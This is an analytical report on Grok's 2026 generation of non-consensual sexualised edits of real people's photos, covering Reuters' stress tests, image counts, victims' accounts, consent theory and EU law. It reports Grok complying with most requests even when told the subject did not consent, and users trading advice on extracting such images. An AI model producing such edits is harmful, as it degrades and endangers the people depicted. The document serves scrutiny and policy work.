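The most systematic test appears in Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters submitted photographs of themselves and colleagues or friends, fully clothed, and in many cases told Grok outright that the subject did not consent. TechStory gives the figures for the first round:

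- Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests, or 82%.
- In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had described the subject as particularly vulnerable, for example as a survivor of abuse.
- In 17 cases, they had said that they would use the picture to degrade the person.

Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* reports that Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests (67%) in a second round of tests. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests.

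Reporters looking for failures wrote these prompts, so 82% isn't the rate at which Grok complied with ordinary users. The test is still damning because users told Grok that the subjects hadn't consented, which a system usually can't determine for itself, and this made little difference. The Irish Examiner's version of the story, *Grok still produces sexualized images*, notes that Grok's public account was no longer producing such images in the large numbers seen in early January.

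Abuse on X continued at a lower level. In April, NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* reported dozens of sexualised AI images of real women posted there over the previous month. By June, the Canadian regulator accepted that X and xAI had added several layers of safeguards, but it found that the companies had not demonstrated how well the safeguards worked. In July, xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI Sues Grok User For Generating Nonconsensual Sexualized Deepfakes*.

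### How many images, and of whom

Several groups tried to measure the surge in abusive edits as it happened. Their headline figures range from thousands an hour to three million in total, mainly because they counted different things over different days.

| Count | Images examined | Dates | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1–7 January | Estimate covers 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million (41%) |
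| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | About 3 million of 4.6 million (65%); about 23,000 appeared to show children |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Genevieve Oh | @Grok's images over 24 hours | 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour |

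Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images that contained women and another to judge whether those images were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They applied the resulting share to an analytics company's count of all the images Grok had posted. They call their estimate conservative.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, used a smaller sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group found 12,995 sexualised images in a sample of 20,000 and scaled this up to 3,002,712. Random error for that share, about 65%, is well under one percentage point either way. The error is proportionally larger for sexualised images of children. The group found 101 of these in the sample, each representing about 230 in the full set, which gives the estimate of 23,000. A different random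 sample could easily have contained 80 or 120, so chance alone leaves a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. This range doesn't account for mistakes in judging age from a picture, which are hard to avoid.

The counts of 1.8 million and 3 million differ mostly because The Times counted only women, while the Center counted men, women and children. The Independent reports that almost two million of the Center's three million images showed women, which is close to The Times's figure. A weakness of both counts is that they depend on a classifier's criteria for what is sexual. The Center included people in swimwear, so an ordinary-looking beach picture could qualify.

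The AI Forensics figure comes from *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). Bouchaud had Google's Gemini describe each picture and checked 100 of them by hand. Most of the images predate the peak, and the collection was not exhaustive, so multiplying its 53% by The Times's total would not give a reliable estimate. In the report's best-known figure about minors, Gemini judged that 2% of images, about 400, showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Most of these were not sexualised. On manual inspection, Bouchaud identified 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young.

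The figure that spread fastest came from Oh, an independent deepfake researcher. *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, puts it at 6,700 sexualised images an hour, or about 160,000 over a full day. The Times's estimate averages 200,000 a day and the Center's about 270,000, so all three are of the same order of magnitude. Oh also calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, a much higher share than anyone else found. If that share held for the same 24 hours, Grok posted about 190,000 images in all that day, well below The Times's average of nearly 490,000. Oh may have seen only part of the output, or used a broader definition of sexual content. Oh's figures also cover a single day near the peak, so they can't represent the whole episode. After X limited the tool to paying users, Oh put the rate at more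 than 1,500 an hour.

None of these counts shows how many images began as photographs of real people, the figure that matters most for judging the danger of photo editing. Grok could also make pictures from text alone, and a classifier that examines only the finished picture can't distinguish these from edited photographs. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok is generating sexualized images of real women on X* cites the detection company Copyleaks, which traces the start of the trend to adult performers who had Grok sexualise their own photographs as advertising. Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal* reports that by the second week of January a sizable part of the visible material came from such performers, including some who were AI-generated. AFP points out that the Center's report did not specify how many of its three million images lacked the subject's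 consent.

Other evidence suggests that a large share of the images started from real photographs. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok. When the mention was a reply, it came from someone other than the original poster 97.5% of the time. Only about a quarter of all the mentions asked for images, so the figure for edits could be different. Public figures appeared in just 6% of the generated pictures. A model needs a photograph to depict someone it didn't learn in training, so recognisable pictures of ordinary users must mostly have come from their own posts. The 102 requests that Reuters counted are the clearest evidence, because each one started from a photograph, but they cover only ten minutes.

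The counts also leave out pictures made in the app and on the website, because they cover only what Grok posted publicly on X. xAI told the Canadian regulator that it had no reliable way to count harmful images in the app or on the website. The counts are of images rather than people, and someone can make dozens of pictures from one woman's photograph, as happened to several of the women who spoke to reporters.

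Given this uncertainty, the regulator reasonably declined to take a position on the volume. But even if only one in ten of The Times's 1.8 million images began as a photograph of a stranger who had not agreed to the edit, that would still be 180,000 non-consensual edits in nine days.

### Two women's accounts

On New Year's Eve, Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photograph on X that her fiancé had taken of her in a red dress, in bed with her black cat. The next day she noticed that users were asking the chatbot Grok to undress her by editing the photograph to show her in a bikini. She told Reuters that she thought little of the requests because she assumed Grok would not comply.

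Nearly naked pictures of her were soon circulating on X. When she protested there, other users asked for more explicit ones. She described feeling shame "for a body that is not even mine". The software had invented the body but kept her real face and bedroom.

Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, alleges something similar in a lawsuit against xAI and X Corp., filed in a federal court in California on 18 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) summarises the complaint, whose allegations are unproven.

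According to the complaint, Al-Khatahtbeh had posted a photograph of herself in a fur coat and a hijab. On about 2 January she found that several accounts had asked Grok for sexual images of her in replies to the photograph, and that Grok had posted them. Some showed her in bikinis and lingerie. One removed her hijab along with her clothes, and others put a racial slur and a derogatory word on her forehead. She alleges that when she reported the pictures, X hid them from her but not from anyone else. She went to the police on about 3 January, and about nine days later they advised her to make her account private. The complaint alleges that some of the images were still public on 20 March.

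The complaint treats the removal of the hijab as an injury in its own right, one that "specifically targeted her religious presentation and identity". The counts of sexualised images don't capture this kind of harm. A picture of a woman with uncovered hair contains nothing that a nudity filter would look for, and it is offensive only because of who she is and how she chooses to appear. Grok is not the only tool that can make this edit. Bot Mutiny also notes tests by The Guardian in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all removed a hijab from a picture of a woman, although that woman was AI-generated.

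Al-Khatahtbeh says that she never had a Grok account and never accepted xAI's terms of service. People whose photos are edited in these cases are usually in the same position. Riana Pfefferkorn makes the same point in PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* about people who have no X account, since someone else can post a picture of them or their child.

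People whose photographs were altered during the episode had little recourse. Maddie, a 23-year-old student, told Bloomberg that two strangers had altered a picture of her with her boyfriend in a bar, and that X never answered her reports. Mikomi, a costume performer, posted a notice that she did not consent to AI edits of her photographs and also tried blocking Grok, but neither worked. In India, a woman whom Deepfake Watch's *The Great Undressing* calls Nisha had uploaded only her profile picture. After she criticised the trend, a user had Grok undress her in that picture. She reported the result, and X replied that it broke no rules.

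Several of these women became targets, or bigger targets, because they had objected. In these cases the edit serves as punishment for speaking out, even though everyone reading the threads could see that Grok had made the picture.

### The older trade in nudification apps

Nudification, which means editing a photograph of a clothed person so that they appear undressed, was a business before it became widely visible through Grok. Reuters describes services that ran for years on niche websites and in Telegram channels and usually required some effort or payment.

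Reliable figures on the trade are scarce, partly because its operators have good reason to keep quiet. Storyboard18's *Grok NSFW backlash reignites debate over how far AI chatbots should go* puts the revenue from tools for making or altering explicit images at tens of millions of dollars a year. It cites unnamed investigations, and the category is wider than nudification, so the figure is a rough guide. Indicator describes dedicated nudifiers as making millions and reaching millions of people.

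By Oh's count, Grok was posting 6,700 sexualised images an hour, while the other five leading sites for this material averaged 79 new undressing images an hour. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the Grok figure includes pictures that were only suggestive. At 79 an hour, with no public outcry to interrupt it, a site would produce almost 700,000 images in a year, about as many as Grok posted in four days at Oh's rate.

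MrDeepfakes, an older forum and one of the largest sites for fake sexual material about real people, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 individuals at its peak in 2023, according to academic research that Conger and colleagues cite. It closed in 2025. That is about eleven videos per person, though the totals can't be compared directly with those for still pictures on X because videos took more work to make. People also had to seek out MrDeepfakes, whereas the fakes on X appeared under the subject's own post, where her friends and colleagues would see them.

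The two markets overlap. In *Sexualized images on X* (Marsh), the research organisation AlgorithmWatch describes posts on X that promoted nudification by offering to show the reader a neighbour without clothes, and complains that X blocked its research into the problem. Indicator, citing the technology site 404 Media, reports that Telegram users traded advice on making sexual deepfakes with Grok. One complained that the public requests on X would ruin it for everyone else and should be made in private groups.

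Publicity led X to restrict the @Grok account within about two weeks, while people who used the same software without drawing attention kept their access for longer. Dedicated nudifiers face less of this pressure because undressing people in photos is their product, and their operators have no other business to protect. Pressures that work on a general-purpose editor, such as bad press and the threat of losing advertisers, therefore do little against nudifiers.

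### Humiliation, propaganda and fraud

Users also had Grok alter photographs in ways that had little to do with sex. One user had a picture of Mikomi, a cancer survivor, altered to refer to her illness. Bouchaud describes users replying to a teenager's post with demands that Grok put her in a Nazi uniform and, in a separate edit, mock her with a disability. Grok complied each time. As with the hijab, someone who knew nothing about the person pictured would not see the full cruelty of the edit.

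Some edits also targeted people who had died. On 7 January an immigration agent in Minneapolis shot and killed Renée Good. Indicator reports that Grok altered an image of her body to put it in a bikini, and added a swastika to swimwear in an edit of a Holocaust survivor's photograph. Both edits used a record of a real person's suffering to mock that person. Neither could deceive anyone who knew the original, and deception was evidently not the aim.

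Bouchaud identified more than 350 public figures in the AI Forensics sample of Grok's images, about a third of them politicians, including Donald Trump, Narendra Modi and Emmanuel Macron. A picture of a politician is not in itself abuse, and much of this material was presumably satire. But Bouchaud also found Nazi symbols and propaganda for the terrorist group ISIS, some of it made by swapping one flag for another in an existing image. Such edits are easy to make with the software and can turn a harmless or historical picture into recruitment propaganda.

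An uploaded photograph matters less for false news about famous people, because a model may already be able to generate their faces without one. When US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, fake images of the event spread widely. Indicator reports that the maker of one of the most popular fakes told AFP he had used Google's Nano Banana Pro.

Fraud differs again, because it usually harms the person who believes the picture, and the picture may have no subject. In the same month, a supposed whistleblower at a food delivery company drew a large audience with a post on Reddit. The journalist Casey Newton exposed the post as a hoax with the help of SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, which showed that the whistleblower's company badge was AI-made. The badge was meant to convince a reporter that its holder worked where he claimed to, and a forged identity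 card can be used to deceive a bank or a landlord in the same way.

Faked photographs of damage could similarly support a false refund or insurance claim. Tan and colleagues found that text prompts alone can produce convincing ones, but a dishonest claimant would have reason to prefer an editor because an insurer can compare the picture with the policyholder's actual car. An edited photograph keeps the car's real number plate and existing scratches.

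## Consent of the person in the photograph

Julie Yukari let her fiancé photograph her and posted the picture on X. Strangers then asked Grok to undress her in it. She had never agreed to that, and her posting it publicly doesn't excuse them.

Consent here means a permission that the subject gives to particular people for a particular use of a picture. Four permissions matter:

1. to be photographed
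2. to have the photograph published
3. to have it altered
4. to have the altered version shared

People often consent to one step in the making, editing or sharing of a photograph but not to the next. A woman may let her partner photograph her in the bath but not want anyone else to see the picture. Yukari published her photograph but did not give anyone permission to alter it. A patient about to start chemotherapy may ask a friend to edit her portrait so that she can see how she would look bald, and be horrified when the friend posts the result.

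Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, similarly separates a sexual act, a picture of the act and the distribution of that picture. A couple secretly filmed having sex in a rented flat have consented to the sex but not to the filming. The separation also distinguishes nudification from revenge porn. De Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, points out that the victim of revenge porn didn't agree to the spread of real footage, or sometimes to its recording, whereas the victim of a pornographic deepfake didn't agree to the use of her face in it. A nudified picture therefore lacks consent even before anyone shares it.

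Each permission also has limits. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, argues that publishing a picture doesn't permit every use of it, just as showing an intimate photograph to a partner doesn't permit the partner to post it online. The woman at the bus stop could agree to be edited into a blue coat but object to a swimsuit. EU data-protection law likewise requires consent to be specific.

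### Whose permission counts

The subject, the photographer and the uploader may be three different people. In Yukari's case, her fiancé took the picture and strangers uploaded it to the editor. With a wedding photograph, the photographer may own the copyright, the bride may upload the file, and forty guests may be in the frame. The photographer can license copies of the picture, but a license isn't evidence that the guests consent to having their faces edited.

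A company might claim that users give permission when they accept a social network's terms of service. Benn replies that hardly anyone who clicks "accept" knows what they are agreeing to or can realistically refuse, so the click doesn't qualify as consent under almost any serious theory. Benn also argues that consent to sexual images works differently from consent to most other things. A proxy can approve surgery for an unconscious patient, but not pornography of that patient. Benn thinks people arguably can't give open-ended permission for such images in advance either.

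### Pictures of nobody

When a model invents a woman at a bus stop from a text prompt, there is nobody to ask.

Benn distinguishes two ways in which a picture can be "of" someone. It can look like them, or it can have what Benn calls a material connection to them, meaning that it derives from a photograph that recorded them. Likeness alone may not be enough. Benn borrows an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling across sand happens to trace a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, so the lines don't depict him. By the same reasoning, a generated face that resembles a stranger by accident isn't a picture of that stranger. But if the user wrote the prompt to produce a recognisable person, Benn holds that this person's consent matters even though the user supplied no photograph.

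The material connection between a photograph and the person in it can also matter when the person can't be recognized. A photograph of someone from the neck down is still a photograph of them. On this view, an abuser who nudifies a woman's picture and crops off her head has still made a sexual image of her, even though neither her friends nor a face-recognition filter could identify her.

Benn argues that the person in a photograph keeps a claim over an edited version, even though the editor redraws every pixel. Photographers have always doctored pictures, and no line between a photograph and a doctored one is sharp enough to cancel the subject's claim. Victorian studios, for example, routinely removed freckles and slimmed waists. Benn suggests that the claim has a limit, and that one pixel of someone's skin colour in a picture of somebody else is probably too little to support it. The same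 probably applies to the faint trace that any one training photograph leaves in an invented face.

The material connection is also open to objection, because a photographer is as much a cause of the picture as the person who posed, yet nobody calls it a picture of the photographer. Benn concedes that no answer would satisfy everyone, and holds that the claim grows stronger as the likeness improves. Most abusive edits are easy cases by this standard because they have both connections.

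### What the editor cannot see

Suppose the woman at the bus stop uploads her own picture and types "put me in a swimsuit", and a colleague uploads the same file with the same words. A filter that uses only the picture and the text cannot distinguish the two requests, because they are identical. The word "me" doesn't establish that the user is the woman in the picture, since anyone can type it.

Suppose a filter can't distinguish between 1,000 requests, and the subject has agreed to the edit in 700 of them. Allowing them all produces 300 edits without consent, while refusing them all blocks 700 that the subject agreed to. Refusing half at random allows about 150 edits without consent and blocks about 350 with it. A better model can't improve on this trade-off, because the input doesn't show whether the subject agreed.

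An uploader who writes "She said it was fine" has not proved that the person in the photograph consented, since anyone can write that. But an admission such as "She doesn't know about this" is worth believing, because the uploader gains nothing by inventing it. Grok often ignored such admissions in Reuters' tests.

A company may also have information that the model lacks. X knew which account had posted a photograph and which account was asking for the edit. When the two differ, the company has good reason to be cautious about a sexual request. Comparing accounts is an imperfect check, though, because people also post pictures of their friends, and the friend may be neither the poster nor the requester.

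### Is it wrong to make a picture that nobody sees?

Benn argues that neither privacy nor defamation fully explains what is wrong with a faked nude. The picture exposes nothing private, since the body is invented. Defamation requires that the picture make its subject look depraved or ridiculous, but a fake that shows a child as a victim of abuse plainly wrongs the child without doing that.

In 2020 the philosopher Carl Öhman proposed a hypothetical case that also rules out most other explanations. As Kirkpatrick retells it, one person puts pictures of themselves online and another uses them to make a pornographic deepfake. The subject can never find out, and nobody else can ever see the file or learn that it exists. Öhman expects most people to think that the maker still does something wrong. Yet most people don't condemn a private sexual fantasy about the same person, which is also hidden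 and without consent. It is therefore hard to condemn the deepfake without also condemning the fantasy, a problem Öhman called the pervert's dilemma.

Öhman tries to resolve the problem by looking beyond the two individuals, arguing that pornographic deepfakes belong to a social system that degrades women and that a single file is morally significant because of its place in that system. Kirkpatrick accepts that this explains why the practice is so serious for women, but objects that a rich, straight, white man in the same position would also be wronged, and gender oppression can't explain why. Benn similarly complains that arguments of this type explain why society might object to the picture but leave out the particular grievance of the person in it.

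Kirkpatrick argues that the wrong of a deepfake lies in making it. People have an interest in deciding who may do what with their image, and this interest matters even when nothing bad follows, much as a trespasser wrongs a homeowner by walking through an empty house and leaving it spotless. Unlike a fantasy, which stays in someone's head, a deepfake uses the subject's features to make a lasting object that shows them doing things they never chose to do.

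This argument depends on the reader sharing its starting intuition, and Kirkpatrick admits that people who see the private deepfake as an extension of fantasy are at a stalemate with those who don't. The stalemate matters less for policy than for philosophy because real files don't come with Öhman's guarantees. They sit on phones that other people pick up, and anyone using a hosted editor has already sent the photograph to a company. Even someone who thinks that only sharing is wrong has reason to object to making a picture that could easily get out.

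### Sharing and self-presentation

De Ruiter argues that whether a deepfake is morally problematic depends on whether the subject would object to the portrayal, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. The subject's objection is the distinctive factor. Because other people know us largely through our faces and voices, de Ruiter proposes a right to digital self-representation, under which others may not manipulate realistic images of us into portrayals we would reject. Women who spoke to a journalist about fake pornography of themselves described wanting to shout "That's not me!" even though the face was recognisably theirs.

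Intent is on the list because the subject's consent isn't always enough. De Ruiter imagines an extremist politician whose team commissions a fake recording of the politician insulting a minority, openly labelled as fake, to stir up ethnic tension before an election. The politician has agreed and nobody is fooled, but the recording is still wrong because it harms other people.

The philosophers Story and Jenkins, writing about pornographic deepfakes in 2023, focus on distribution. As Kirkpatrick summarises their account, spreading deliberately false representations of someone without their consent tampers with their social identity, roughly who they are to other people. Everyone has an interest in managing their own relationships, and a fake interferes with that. Story and Jenkins doubt that making such a picture and keeping it strictly private is inherently wrong.

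Kirkpatrick objects that both theories explain only what is wrong with spreading a fake. That is a fair description of Story and Jenkins's theory, and they accept the consequence. It is less fair to de Ruiter, who says explicitly that a pornographic deepfake would wrong its subject even if only the subject ever saw it. But de Ruiter's explanation depends on how other people come to know us, so it doesn't cover a deepfake that nobody else sees.

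Another of Kirkpatrick's objections concerns fakes whose content is true. Someone could use a body double and face-swapping software to copy, frame by frame, a scene that a pornographic actor really performed and released. The copy would tell viewers nothing false about the actor's life, yet Kirkpatrick thinks it would wrong the actor. Kirkpatrick compares this to a creditor who steals a chequebook and forges a cheque for exactly the £50 he is owed. The sum is right, but only the account holder had the authority to sign. An image editor makes more ordinary cases easy. For example, someone could insert an employee into a photograph of a demonstration that the employee really attended, and send it to the employer. The employee would have good reason to be angry even though the fake was accurate.

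### Deception and the "AI" label

A clear label does not remove the wrong to the person in the photograph, because that wrong is not deception, just as a forged signature wrongs the signatory even if the bank spots it. De Ruiter agrees that an explicit warning can prevent deception, but the subject's objection to the portrayal remains. Kirkpatrick argues more bluntly that a watermark changes what viewers believe, but the use of the face is still unauthorised.

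*Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (Rini and Cohen, 2022) describes three harms, two of which can occur even when everybody knows the picture is fake.

The term "virtual domination" describes treating a real person as a toy. Reddit users casually ordered videos of named actresses in sex acts the users chose, and some asked for videos of former girlfriends or acquaintances. The users knew the videos were fake because they had commissioned them.

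Illocutionary harm means forcing someone into a speech act they didn't want to perform. Rini and Cohen illustrate it with a legend, almost certainly untrue, in which Lyndon Johnson wants to spread a rumour that his opponent has sex with pigs. When an aide protests that nobody will believe it, Johnson replies that he just wants to make the man deny it. A fake picture of the act would be harder to ignore than a rumour, and its target would have to choose between a humiliating denial and a silence that looks suspicious. Yukari faced a similar choice, and protesting made things worse for her. Rini and Cohen argue that this harm is distinct from distress, because compelled speech injures a person as a speaker, as a forced confession does.

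The third harm, panoptic gaslighting, does require someone to believe the altered image, but that someone is the person in the photograph. Rini and Cohen cite experiments in which people saw doctored photographs of themselves beside things such as broken pencils and opened envelopes, and later became more likely to remember, falsely, having done the damage. A campaign of small alterations could in principle make someone distrust their own memory. Rini and Cohen call this the most speculative of their harms, and the experiments support only small errors about trivial events, not the breakdown they imagine. Labelling the photographs as edited would clearly help, though.

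Rini and Cohen concede that forged letters and rumours can do the same kinds of damage. As with manual retouching, the difference they see is ease.

A label therefore helps mainly against harms that depend on people believing the image is real, such as fraud. Labels may also lower people's trust in genuine recordings, as de Ruiter notes, by frequently reminding them that convincing fakes exist.

### Hard cases

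Elon Musk chose to share the Grok picture of himself in a bikini, so it wronged nobody, but Yukari was wronged by a picture of her in the same sort of garment. Benn can explain the difference without appealing to nudity. Benn follows the philosopher Michael Rea in counting a picture as pornography when it is reasonable to expect that most of its intended audience will use it as pornography. A nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe can therefore be pornography in *Hustler* but not in *Life*, and an ordinary beach picture becomes pornography on a hard-core website. A bikini edit posted for a crowd that has been demanding one also fits the definition. An edit made purely to mock might not, and the broader theories of de Ruiter and Kirkpatrick explain that case better because they also cover pictures that aren't sexual.

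**Removing a religious garment.** A picture of a fully dressed woman without her hijab isn't pornography by most definitions. De Ruiter's theory applies most directly, since the edit presents her in a way that goes against her will and her sense of who she is. In Al-Khatahtbeh's case the edits were also sexual, and her complaint, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, calls the removal "not incidental to the sexualization". But a woman who no longer covers her hair might want the same edit made to her old photographs, and a list of garments that can't be removed would block her request as well as a harasser's.

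When a family restores a dead relative's portrait, the person in it can't consent, but also can't suffer most of the harms that Rini and Cohen describe. Unless the person left instructions, De Ruiter would ask the next of kin, who usually know best what the person would have wanted. The actor Robin Williams, for example, left instructions barring commercial use of his image for 25 years after his death. Repairing scratches on a portrait is among the safest edits, though the family should check that the editor hasn't also changed the shape of the person's nose or lightened their skin. If Benn is right that nobody can consent to sexual images for someone else, a widow can approve the restoration of her husband's portrait but can't approve an edit that makes him nude.

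When someone cuts a former partner out of a photograph, the finished picture doesn't show him, attributes nothing to him and uses none of his features. Kirkpatrick's objection to using someone's face as raw material therefore doesn't apply, and neither of Benn's connections remains. Requiring his consent would let him veto edits to other people's holiday photographs. If his absence misleads someone, such as a court trying to establish who attended a child's birthday party, the wrong is deception, and disclosing the edit would remedy it.

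**Satire of a politician.** A politician would object to most satire, so a strict reading of de Ruiter's first test would condemn nearly all of it. De Ruiter says that the right doesn't let people control every portrayal of themselves, but leaves its boundaries to later work. Kirkpatrick permits caricatures and oil paintings because the artist interprets the subject through skill and labour, whereas a deepfake simulates the subject. This distinction makes the same joke acceptable as a drawing and wrong as an edited photograph. It also handles manual retouching badly, because a skilled forger puts a good deal of labour into a fake nude, which Kirkpatrick surely doesn't want to excuse. A better answer is that the politician has a claim, but the public's interest in mocking power can outweigh it when the picture comments on what the politician does in office and nobody could take it for real.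 That interest doesn't justify a sexual picture of a politician made for its own sake.

**Clothing try-on.** Someone who uploads their own photograph to see a jacket on themselves grants the third permission and keeps control of the fourth, as long as the shop doesn't reuse the picture in an advertisement. Trying a birthday coat on a friend's photograph before buying it seems harmless, and most people would forgive it, but trying lingerie on a colleague's photograph isn't harmless, even though the software performs the same operation. Kirkpatrick's example of taking a stranger's photograph to a hairdresser involves the person in the picture much less, because the stranger is only a reference for a style and somebody else gets the haircut.

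Kirkpatrick's theory is the hardest to apply to such mild edits. To turn the woman's coat blue, an editing model processes and redraws her face, which looks like the use of biometric features that the theory forbids. But the edit attributes no new act to her, and it would be odd to call it a serious wrong. How an edit portrays the person seems to matter more than whether an algorithm processed her face.

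### Checking for consent

The picture and the instruction don't show whether the person pictured consented, so a system that checks for consent has to get that information from somewhere else. Three designs could do this.

The most direct check is to match the uploader's live face to the photograph. The uploader turns on a camera, the software checks that a living person is in front of it, and a face-recognition network compares that person with the subject. The network produces a similarity score like those used to measure identity preservation, and this score also needs a threshold. If the threshold is strict, the software rejects people whose photograph is old, blurred or taken from the side, but if it is loose, the software can accept someone who looks like the subject, such as a sister.

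A face match shows that the uploader is the subject, but an abusive partner could still be coercing them. It also covers nobody else in the frame. In a group photograph of five friends, the check verifies only one, so the system must then check the other four faces or forbid changes to those people. Strict use of the check would also block many harmless requests, such as restoring the grandfather's portrait or removing a stranger from behind a toddler. Some people can't or won't take part, including those without a working camera and women who cover their faces and would have to unveil for a technology company. Everyone who does take part has to hand over biometric data to edit a snapshot.

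An opt-in likeness register would let people record in advance which edits they allow and by whom. An actor could permit changes of costume by one studio, and a grandmother could permit her family to do anything short of undressing her. A register can express the limits of consent much better than a face match can, and people could withdraw an entry later. Its difficulty lies in finding the right entry. If the uploader says who the subject is, the software makes one comparison. If it has to search the whole register, errors multiply with the number of entries:

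$$\text{expected false matches} = N f,$$

where $N$ is the number of people enrolled and $f$ is the chance that two strangers match. With ten million people and a chance of one in a million, each search returns about ten strangers on average, and the system might apply one of their permissions to someone who never gave any.

A consent register needs a rule for people who aren't in it. If the editor treats a missing entry as refusal, it must decline to edit photographs of almost everyone, because most people will never enrol. If it treats a missing entry as consent, the register becomes an opt-out list, and people must give their faces to a database to stop strangers from editing their photographs. A central file of faces and names would also be useful to stalkers and governments, and people can't change their faces after a leak as they can a password.

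Opt-out settings on posts are the easiest design to implement. The person who posts a photograph ticks a box, and the platform's own editing tool stops working on it. This needs no biometrics, and it would have helped in the many cases where people asked Grok for edits under the original post. It would also have protected Mikomi better than her written notice, which nobody had to obey. But a screenshot doesn't carry the setting with it, and the developers of other editing tools have no reason to check for it. Only the person who posted the picture can tick the box, so a woman in a friend's photograph depends on the friend to do it.

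The default setting matters more than the checkbox itself, because most users never change their settings. If editing starts switched on, the platform treats their inattention as permission. Starting with editing switched off would come much closer to consent, and users who want their pictures remixed could easily allow it. Even then, the poster's permission for playful edits does not amount to the subject's permission for sexual ones.

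None of these designs can be enforced on an open-weight model running on a home computer. On hosted systems, it makes sense to require stronger proof of consent for edits that could do more harm. A change to the colour of a coat can go ahead without proof, because a mistake would do the subject almost no harm. An intimate edit of a real-looking person could do serious harm, and the uploader's word is worthless as proof, so a company has to verify consent properly or refuse.

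## Which edits the law forbids

Since 2 December 2026, it has been illegal in the European Union to market an image editor for undressing real people without their consent. The ban comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In England and Wales, the criminal law mainly targets the person who makes or shares the picture, while the main US federal law requires websites to remove it after someone posts it. These laws all apply to nude or sexual images, so they leave out many edits that would wrong the person in the photograph.

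### Who can break the EU ban

The new rule covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. A parallel rule covers child sexual abuse material, for which consent is irrelevant. Both rules amend Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices.

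In the AI Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. A provider breaks the ban in either of two cases. The first is when the system's intended purpose is to make such material, as with a dedicated nudification app. The ban depends on consent, so it can allow a tool that adult performers use on their own pictures. But under recital 12, one of the explanatory notes that precede the regulation's articles, the provider of such a tool should build in a reliable way to collect and prove the subject's consent. The regulation doesn't name a method, but a live face match might meet that standard, while a ticked box probably wouldn't.

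The second case applies to general-purpose editors such as Grok and ChatGPT. The provider is liable if intimate material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system works, if users can get it without significant technical modification, and if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A one-off output doesn't make the provider liable, because nobody could reproduce it. Nor does the ability to generate nudes by itself, since recital 12 explicitly lets providers develop it.

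Most disputes will probably be about the safeguards. Recital 12's examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abusive users. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable tricks. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report. The regulation doesn't put a number on "sufficiently". If an editor received a million abusive requests a year and blocked 99.9% of them, it would still make 1,000 intimate fakes, and a regulator would have to decide whether that was good enough. The word "demonstrably" could matter more, because a provider that couldn't show how well its safeguards worked, as the Canadian regulator found of X and xAI, would struggle to comply with the EU rule.

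Open-weight models fit this scheme poorly, because the developer can't correct misuse it never sees. Recital 12 allows for this by making the corrective measures it expects depend on how the provider released the system, but it doesn't explain what counts as a significant technical modification. Deleting a filter from a downloaded program may take one line of code, while retraining a model on nude pictures takes much more work, so a court might treat only the retraining as significant. The AI Act also distinguishes a model from a system, so a developer who publishes only the weights may not be the provider of a "system", although someone who builds an undressing app on those weights clearly is.

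The ban is narrower for deployers, who use a system rather than supply it. They break it only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. A photo studio doesn't break the ban if it gets a nude by accident, or if it recolours coats with a badly protected editor. It does break the ban if it gets around a well-protected editor's safeguards to undress someone in a photo.

Most abusive uploaders aren't deployers under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, because the definition that applies to Article 5 excludes anyone who uses a system "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". Someone who sells undressed pictures through a Telegram channel is a deployer, but a teenager who undresses a classmate's photograph at home probably isn't. The teenager's liability depends on national criminal law, which varies. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires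 member states to criminalise fakes of people in sexually explicit activities, but only when the maker publishes them, and states have until June 2027 to comply.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the ban for the largest products. It supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and the Commission has similar powers over AI embedded in very large platforms such as X. The AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties to make a company submit to an investigation or make corrections, and it must publish its decisions. In early December 2026 the ban was only days old, so no rulings had clarified its vaguer terms.

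### Where "manipulating" begins

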